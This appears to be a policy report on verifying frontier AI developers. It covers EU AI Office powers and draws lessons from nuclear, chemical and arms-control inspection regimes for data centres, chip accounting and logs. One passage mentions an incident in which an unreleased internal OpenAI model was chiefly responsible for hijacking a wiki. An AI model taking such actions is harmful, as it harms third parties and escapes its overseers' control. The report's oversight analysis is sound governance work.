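The EU's AI Act comes closest to direct international inspection of AI developers. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the rules for such models, and it must leave the work to its AI Office. The main powers are these:

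- *Documents.* Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- *Evaluations.* Under Article 92 the AI Office may test a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access through a programming interface (an API, the channel by which software sends requests to a model) or by other means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts.
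- *Safeguards and recall.* Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- *Fines.* Article 101 sets a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers refusing access and giving misleading answers as well as breaking the substantive rules. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

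For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling would be €1.2 billion.

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act, did not directly affect these powers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details of access, which go much further than the phrase "including source code" suggests. Officials may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer stop logging what they do, which is important for testing because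 a developer that could read the officials' questions could train its next model to pass them.

When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

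Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act don't mention entering offices or questioning employees, though Euratom and the European Central Bank can do both. Officials can examine a known model very closely, but they have fewer ways to discover one that its developer hasn't disclosed.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, access was voluntary. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once its powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

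The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce serious risks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the office very cooperative before August. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may partly make up for its lack of a right to question staff.

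On 11 September Regnier went further and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Their demands suggest that the Commission had so far used little more than its power to ask questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations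 for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to begin with technical dialogues with developers.

The Hugging Face break-in shows a more basic limit, which is that some of the EU's rules don't cover models that developers keep internal. According to the European Commission, a developer must report a model in the most capable class once it knows it is building one. But the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents begin only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The Commission's strongest threat, a recall, would take away a developer's European customers, but the model would still run on the company's own servers in the United States.

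### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation approach to AI. A new International AI Organization would write minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. Each government would put the standards into law and license its own developers. In their example, models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would all need a licence. The organisation would then certify the country, not its companies, after checking that its laws meet the standards and that its regulator can enforce them.

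Participating states would refuse to import AI products from a country without a certificate, along with other goods that its AI had helped to make. They could also refuse to sell it chips and models. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that each government has to impose them to keep its own certificate. They admit that the system could collapse quickly if one large market left.

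The main attraction of auditing governments or regulators rather than companies is that a developer's secrets stay with its own government. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks such audits as more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than inspections of large data centres. A state might accept them long before it accepted foreign inspectors at OpenAI or DeepSeek.

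The trade penalty is less convincing for the countries that matter most. Suppose the 20 countries that endorsed the September call had set up such an organisation and the United States had failed its audit. Those countries would have had to give up American models and goods made using them, at great cost to their own companies. American developers would have lost customers too, but they could probably have withstood the losses for longer. The threat works much better against a country that needs foreign chips and models.

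The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence projects, on the grounds that agreement on those would probably take longer. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions in other countries. Auditors would therefore need a rule for a developer that trains one model for both civilian customers and an army.

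### A weak regulator and a protective one

Certification should work well where a regulator is honest but weak. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its significant safety concern. A country might similarly host a data centre with 30,000 chips but have only six officials for AI, none of whom can test a model. In a FATF-style assessment, it would score high for law and low for results. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, its government could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf and still keep the power to punish them. But foreign inspectors would then see the developer's secrets after all, and the developer's home government might object if the developer was based in another country.

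A regulator that protects a national champion is much harder to deal with, because it may have excellent laws and well-trained staff. The United States had long scored well in ICAO's audits when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and a congressional committee later found serious failures in its oversight. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft first, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA did so the day after that. European regulators no longer relied on the American certificate and insisted on reviewing the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. An audit of the FAA's general procedures could not have restored their confidence.

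Sampling would not help much either. Suppose a regulator has 40 inspection files on its developers and has softened two of them to protect its favourite. Auditors who draw eight files at random will pick at least one of the two with probability

$$1 - \frac{32 \times 31}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.36.$$

Even then, the file may look in order because the regulator wrote it. To find the problem, the auditors would have to repeat a test on the model itself.

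One compromise is to divide the work as European banking supervisors do. European governments gave the European Central Bank its supervisory role partly because national supervisors had been too lenient with their own large banks. The central bank leaves about 2,000 smaller banks to national supervisors, but it can take over the supervision of any of them. An AI body could leave everyday supervision to national regulators and keep the right to repeat some of their tests on a developer's own machines. If the body lacked that right, the Chinese government would distrust its certification of an American regulator as much as the regulator's own findings.

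### What auditors would find in the United States and China

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the others. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and is meant to let government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in detail. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it gives officials no general right to test a model or visit a developer. Singer and colleagues support the approach but think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about incidents.

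New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state is also setting up an AI office in the department that supervises its banks and insurers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state had required.

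An auditor using ICAO's headings would give these states reasonable marks for legislation and reporting, and poor ones for licensing and surveillance. It is also unclear whom to audit. ICAO deals with one national aviation authority in each country, whereas the American rules for frontier AI come from several states, and the US Constitution doesn't let states make treaties. The federal government would have to accept the audits on the states' behalf or pass a law of its own. China has a national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023. These assessments deal largely with the content the services may produce, so auditors would need to find out separately who tests for dangerous capabilities.

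The Illinois audits could give a certifying body its first independent records of how American developers follow their own safety rules. The body would have to find out who chose each auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, and whether anyone tested the models that only the company's staff use.

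## Rights of entry: routine, special and challenge inspections

An inspectorate with authority to repeat a regulator's tests on a developer's machines also needs the right to enter the site. Treaties set out who can start an inspection, how much warning the host gets, where inspectors may go and who can refuse them entry. A routine inspection is a planned or randomly timed visit to a declared site and requires no suspicion. The inspectorate requests a special inspection when the declared information is inconsistent. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state demands at a site in another. Inspectors make thousands of routine visits a year, but the IAEA has only once demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state, and no state has requested a challenge inspection from the OPCW.

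| Right | Who starts it | Notice | Where | Who can stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | The IAEA | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material; none for some visits | Agreed points at declared sites | The state may reject individual inspectors |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | As soon as possible after consultation | Further places or information | The state, unless the governing board orders access |
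| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | 24 hours, or 2 during a visit to the same site | Any part of a nuclear site, and some places outside it | Outside the site, the state may sometimes offer an alternative |
| OPCW challenge inspection | Any member state | 12 hours before the team enters the country | Anywhere in another member state | Three-quarters of the council, within 12 hours |
| Test-ban on-site inspection (not yet in force) | Any member state | 24 hours before the team enters the country | An area of up to 1,000 km² | Needs 30 votes out of 51 to go ahead |
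| New START inspection (expired 2026) | Either country | Short; inspectors named the base after landing | Declared bases | A quota of 18 a year |

### What IAEA inspectors may enter

The legal texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) give inspectors only a narrow basic right of entry. On a routine inspection, they may see only the accounting records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other places, including reactors. They may make some visits unannounced, but should tell the state roughly when to expect them. Routine inspection of a reactor is also capped at a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days of one inspector's time.

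Before 1991, Iraq hid weapons work at a site where IAEA inspectors regularly visited other buildings. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was largely a response to this, and 144 states had it in force at the end of 2025. Under its rules on "complementary access", inspectors can go to any part of a nuclear site with 24 hours' written notice. If they are already inspecting the site, they can ask to see another building there within two hours. They can also name a place anywhere in the country and take environmental samples there, such as soil or swabs from a wall. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

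The agency may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a state has declared. It must also state its reasons and, where there is a discrepancy, normally hear the state's explanation first. Even so, inspectors use this right well over 100 times a year. They aren't accusing anyone when they make such a visit, which probably explains much of why they use it so often, while states and inspectors have hardly used some other rights.

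### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992 and declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single batch in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces of more plutonium.

Such samples can be dated because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any that a sample contains has formed since. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

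$$e^{\lambda t} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3},$$

which is about 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. The Yongbyon samples had several different ages, which suggested separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that the North Koreans had shown. They had probably made more than they declared, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

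On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon. American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held nuclear waste, which chemists could have used to work out how much plutonium the plant there had produced. North Korea replied that these were military sites with nothing nuclear in them.

Under the safeguards agreement, inspectors obtain such additional access "in agreement with the State". A dispute can go to the governing board and then to arbitration, but the board can demand immediate action if it finds access "essential and urgent". The board made that demand on 25 February, after seeing the photographs, and gave North Korea one month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

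The board referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still did not admit the inspectors to the two sites. In 1994 its operators unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. That October the United States negotiated a deal that froze the plant under IAEA supervision and put off the disputed inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, before the inspection took place, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

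The request did turn a laboratory discrepancy into an open refusal within about a month, so other governments knew that something was wrong. But the IAEA had no means of getting in, and it has been cautious about requesting special inspections since. It never formally requested one in Syria, which refused to let inspectors return to a suspected reactor site that Israel had bombed in 2007.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

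On paper, the OPCW challenge inspection is the strongest right that any of these treaties gives an ordinary member. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a state send inspectors to any place in another member state, declared or not. The council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

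Getting through the door takes longer. According to *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the procedure at an undeclared site is roughly this:

1. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands.
2. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of the landing, it brings the team to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours.
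4. It lets the team in no later than 108 hours after the landing.

The host can therefore have 120 hours (12 + 108), or five days, between the warning and the visit. At a declared chemical plant, the limits add up to about 39 hours.

Five days is too short to remove every trace of a nerve agent. British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village four years after an Iraqi attack. The delay therefore only partly explains why no state has requested a challenge inspection, even after repeated chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England.

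A state that requests a challenge inspection has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services got it. The inspection could also clear the suspect. In 2017 OPCW inspectors visited the Barzah research centre near Damascus and reported nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations, yet the United States, Britain and France bombed it in April 2018, saying it was part of a chemical weapons programme. The strike would have been harder to justify if a challenge inspection had also found nothing. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have requested one instead of bombing.

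Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from the historical record that states do not invoke challenge rights against a suspect that has a great power as its patron. Russia protected Syria from a challenge inspection, although it had no veto and would have needed 30 other members of the OPCW's council to block one. The obstacle was mainly political. War on the Rocks attributes the OPCW's difficulties to disagreements among its members about basic facts, incomplete information, a habit of deciding by consensus and a reluctance to look coercive. Members could also use less confrontational methods, such as the fact-finding missions that the OPCW has sent to Syria since 2014 with the government's consent. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to set a precedent by using the challenge procedure, but none has done so.

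Negotiators of the test-ban treaty made the equivalent right harder to use. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires at least 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection within 96 hours of a request, so 22 members can block it by voting no or abstaining. The request must rest on data from the monitoring network or on a state's own lawful technical intelligence, and the team must arrive within six days of the request. Under the protocol published by the CTBTO, up to 40 inspectors then start work within 72 hours of arriving.

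Treaties still give most challenge rights to institutions. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, analysed the same Uppsala University database as Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Institutional bodies account for 21% of its 99 mechanisms but 9 of the 13 (69%) that provide for challenge verification.

Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. That seems plausible, but 13 is a small number. The database also records only what treaties provide for, so it counts the unused OPCW procedure the same as one that works.

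### Entry by order of the Security Council

UNSCOM had the widest access of any modern inspectorate. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. Iraq had not negotiated these terms and could not lawfully refuse them.

Iraqi officials obstructed the inspectors anyway. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The team eventually left with the papers. Over seven years UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and some 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its inspectors also traced imports of bacterial growth medium, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. After denying any offensive biological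 programme for four years, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

UNSCOM depended on governments for satellite and aerial photographs and for many of its staff. It also began to intercept Iraqi guards' radio traffic, with equipment and help from several countries, to learn how the guards were moving material to keep it from inspectors. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this arrangement, and other equipment installed under cover of the inspections, to spy on the Iraqi military and leadership. The inspectors had left in December 1998, hours before American and British bombing began, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

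The reports gave a factual basis to Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, hired its staff as UN employees to make them more independent of governments. Between November 2002 and March 2003 it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their search teams later found no stockpiles. Near-unlimited entry had allowed the inspectors to reach largely correct findings, but governments could still reject findings they didn't want to believe.

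The Security Council was able to impose such terms on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so it could not impose the same terms on either of them.

### Entry by reciprocity

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty opened sites in the United States and the Soviet Union to inspection, though nobody could compel either country to allow it. American inspectors were resident at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. They checked any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and X-rayed missile canisters. If Soviet guards had turned them away, the Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, could have expected the same treatment.

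Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at other sites for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host had nine hours to take them there. The host knew an inspection was coming but not where, so it had to keep every declared base in order.

Later treaties between the two countries kept this approach. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and its successor, New START, allowed fewer, but each covered more. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the quota at 18. Ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The other eight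 were for sites with only non-deployed systems.

Reciprocal inspections last only as long as both sides want them. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States and China could make a similar exchange over AI, but Norway and Kenya have no comparable sites to offer. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with two-party arrangements between governments and AI companies while states build an international inspectorate. That order seems sensible, but until the inspectorate existed, other countries would have to rely on American and Chinese inspectors' accounts of what they had seen.

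### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors entering a data centre need a record of what should be there. IAEA inspectors use an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential equivalent for data centres that would list chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body that can compel companies to submit the lists, an objection that would not apply to an inspectorate with that power.

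Inspectors don't need to find every chip on the list. If they check *n* of *N* declared chips at random, a given missing chip escapes them with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If *d* chips are missing, all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the accepted chance of missing everything, gives

$$n = N\left(1 - b^{1/d}\right).$$

For 100,000 declared chips and *b* = 5%, the results are as follows.

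| Chips missing (*d*) | Checks needed (*n*) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

At two minutes per chip, one person needs ten hours for 300 checks and nearly a hundred hours for 2,950. Negotiators therefore have to decide how many missing chips would matter. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take nine and a half years to complete the hypothetical frontier training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But once a larger model had written the training text, the same chips could train the small distilled model described earlier in about ten days, and a hundred chips could do it in a little over three months. If the agreement covers only the largest models, 300 checks are plenty, but if it also covers distillation, inspectors need to make many more.

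The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose which chips to check and that the operator cannot fill gaps with chips borrowed from another building. IAEA inspectors sometimes visit several plants at the same time to prevent this, and AI inspectors would need the same right.

Sampling cannot reveal a site that is missing from the list. Suppose a developer has another 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Those chips could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run in just under a year. Inspectors could check all 100,000 declared chips, find each in its place, and have no chance of discovering the others, because *N* counts only declared chips.

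### Entry to data centres

A large data centre is at least as easy to inspect as a reactor in one respect, because nobody can move it before inspectors arrive. An AI inspectorate would need routine access to every declared data centre above an agreed size, with 24 hours' notice for most visits and no notice for a randomly chosen share. It would also need a right like the IAEA's to see other rooms on the same site at two hours' notice, because chips missing from one hall may be in another.

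At the biggest sites, resident inspectors could watch the gates as they did at Votkinsk. The racks that Nvidia has sold since 2024 each hold 72 chips and weigh well over a tonne. A thousand chips fill about 14 of these racks, so they would have to leave by truck. Inspectors at the gate would not learn what the chips inside were computing, so they would still need access to the operator's records.

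Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. This would address the main weakness of the OPCW procedure but could produce many false alarms. If a monitoring system compares the power use of 200 data centres with their declarations every day and wrongly flags one comparison in a thousand, it will raise about 73 false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a written question with a deadline of perhaps a day, and to a special inspection only if the answer doesn't fit the data.

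States should also have a right of challenge, because their intelligence services may know of a building that the inspectorate does not. The OPCW's voting rule is a better model than the test-ban treaty's, under which an accused great power could block an inspection by keeping only 22 of 51 members from voting yes.

### Developers' offices and files that move in minutes

At a developer's offices, inspectors would want test results, internal messages, records of training runs and the chance to question staff. Surprise inspections are much less useful there because staff can quickly move or destroy digital evidence. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example take under three minutes to copy over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the company encrypts its records, an employee can make them unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, and this leaves no physical residue like the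 traces sarin leaves in soil.

The OPCW's 12 hours would therefore be far too long. Its safeguards against removal concern vehicles, and inspectors may not search people leaving the site, so an engineer could carry out a drive in a pocket. The host may also log off computers to protect unrelated secrets, which at an AI company could hide what the inspectors came to see.

When a government is notified of an inspection, the company soon learns of it too. Under the American law on IAEA complementary access, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the government must pass a request for access on to the site's owner or operator as soon as possible. If IAEA inspectors arrive at an American nuclear site unannounced, the national regulator, the NRC, requires the operator to telephone it promptly, and within an hour about the inspectors' credentials. Such checks keep out impostors, but an hour's delay would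 give an AI developer more than enough time to delete a file.

An AI inspectorate should secure the records before it announces a visit. Developers could send it a digital fingerprint of their logs every hour. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors who arrive later can recompute the codes to check whether the logs have changed. A developer that gets 12 hours' notice can then rewrite at most the last hour of logs it made before the notice without being caught. The agreement should also forbid deleting logs once notice is given and treat a missing log as a violation in itself.

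The right of access also has to cover records wherever the company keeps them. Staff in San Francisco can run a model on rented machines in Norway, so a right to enter their office would be of little use if the logs were stored abroad. Each participating state would have to let inspectors preserve and read records held on its territory.

Fingerprints show only that nobody changed the logs after the deposit. To catch a training run that the developer left out of the logs from the start, inspectors would still need the chip-hour accounting described earlier.

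## Finding sites and activities that nobody declared

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can vouch for a state that is cheating. If everything they check is in order, other governments may trust the state more than they would have without inspections. This happened to the IAEA in Iraq.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel, found all of it and reported no diversion. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no right to enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. Iraq then built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant had no security fence, and its power came through a buried cable from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. Western intelligence analysts did not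 recognise it as a nuclear plant.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before the inspectors noticed. The war interrupted the project. In 1991 an Iraqi engineer defected and described the magnets. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

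The IAEA has since added several methods. One is environmental sampling, which works because a laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in particles far too small to see. In 2003 Iranian officials delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for months while they renovated it, but swabs taken afterward still picked up enriched uranium. The agency also buys commercial satellite images and compares exporters' reports of nuclear equipment with the importing state's declarations.

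Analysts in Vienna combine this information with scientific papers and inspection results, and check whether it all fits the state's account of its nuclear programme. At best, they conclude that they have found no indication of undeclared material. The strength of that evidence depends on how many sources they have on the country, and it is rather weak when they have few.

Most of these methods have some equivalent for AI, but environmental sampling does not, because training leaves no residue in a data centre that would show which model the chips trained.

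### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared weapons by January 2016 and of all 27 declared production facilities by July 2018, but that the declaration was far from complete.

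A special team began to examine Syria's declaration in April 2014. Syrian officials said the original documents did not exist or that they could not obtain them, so the team relied on interviews, site visits and samples. Its work led Syria to amend the declaration 17 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, work on five more warfare agents and several thousand munitions. From April 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and full consultations stopped. In 2023 the OPCW still could not account for several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients.

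The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors back in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared may have played a part in the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 locations and settled 7 of the 26 open questions about Syria's declaration. That month they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta.

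In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In early November they also identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

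Even with a cooperative government, the work is slow. The OPCW (2025) told its members that many of the suspected sites are unsecured or hazardous, and that another country has bombed some of them. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could establish what they were. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

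The inspectors could not find these weapons while Assad was in power, but they never certified Syria's declaration. For over a decade they reported that they had destroyed everything Syria declared but could not confirm that the declaration was complete. If an AI inspectorate had to combine its findings on declared sites and on completeness in a single verdict, governments would press it to call a country compliant because it had found nothing wrong at the declared sites.

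### Monitoring without visits

The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, monitors continuously and worldwide for undeclared nuclear tests. Its network, which is still unfinished, will have 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that listen in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 supporting laboratories. A computer centre in Vienna combines the signals to locate each event and sends the data to all member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

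North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Seismic waves alone can't prove that an explosion was nuclear. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site.

Every member gets the same data, so none has to rely on an American or Russian agency's account. But a training run sends no comparable signal across borders. An AI inspectorate could still buy satellite images, including thermal ones, and share them with all its members, but its analysts would have to know roughly where to look.

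### Leads from governments, true and false

Governments often supply information about undeclared sites from their own satellites and spies, known as their national technical means. American photographs led the IAEA to the two disputed sites in North Korea, and member states supplied some of the leads to suspected sites in Syria.

Governments can also give inspectors false leads. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency showed that they were forged. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors in Iraq, later said that they had found something at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence services, and that none of it concerned weapons of mass destruction.

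Governments would be more tempted to send false tips about AI, because a false tip could interrupt a competitor's work or get inspectors into a building that a rival government wants to know about. The inspectorate should therefore look for a second, independent source before it demands entry, and record how often each government's tips prove right. It should give the government that sent the tip only the finding that all members receive.

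### What an undeclared training run leaves behind

Chip purchases are the best trace of undeclared data centres. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking them from the factory onwards instead of hoping to spot secret data centres. Inspectors could compare the number of chips manufacturers sold into a country with the number declared at its data centres. The comparison would have to be very accurate, because if a country has bought a million chips, a 3% error is 30,000 chips, enough for the hypothetical 116-day training run described earlier.

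Smugglers also use front companies and false labels. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at perhaps $30,000 each. Chips that a country makes itself, or bought before the accounting began, are even harder to trace. Devices could eventually help trace chips, but only those they are attached to.

Power and heat are the next best evidence. A training run draws a lot of electricity for weeks, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres, but that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method. An operator can hide this evidence by burying the power cable, as Iraq did, or releasing the heat into a river. It can also put the chips beside an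 aluminium smelter, which may already draw several hundred megawatts.

Construction is easy to see when the site is large and new. Epoch AI identifies and measures data centres from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. However, it starts its search with announcements, news reports and databases. A government hiding a data centre would keep it out of these sources, and could also put it in an existing factory or a tunnel.

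Network traffic is weak evidence if all the chips are in one place, because almost none of it leaves the building. It is more useful if a developer spreads the work over several sites. Suppose six clusters of 5,000 chips each hold a two-terabyte copy of the trillion-weight model. If each cluster sent out a full update after every ten-second training step, it would need 1.6 terabits a second, which would be conspicuous. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates only every few hundred steps, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits a second, about what 600 households use to stream video. The operator can encrypt this traffic and make it look like a routine backup.

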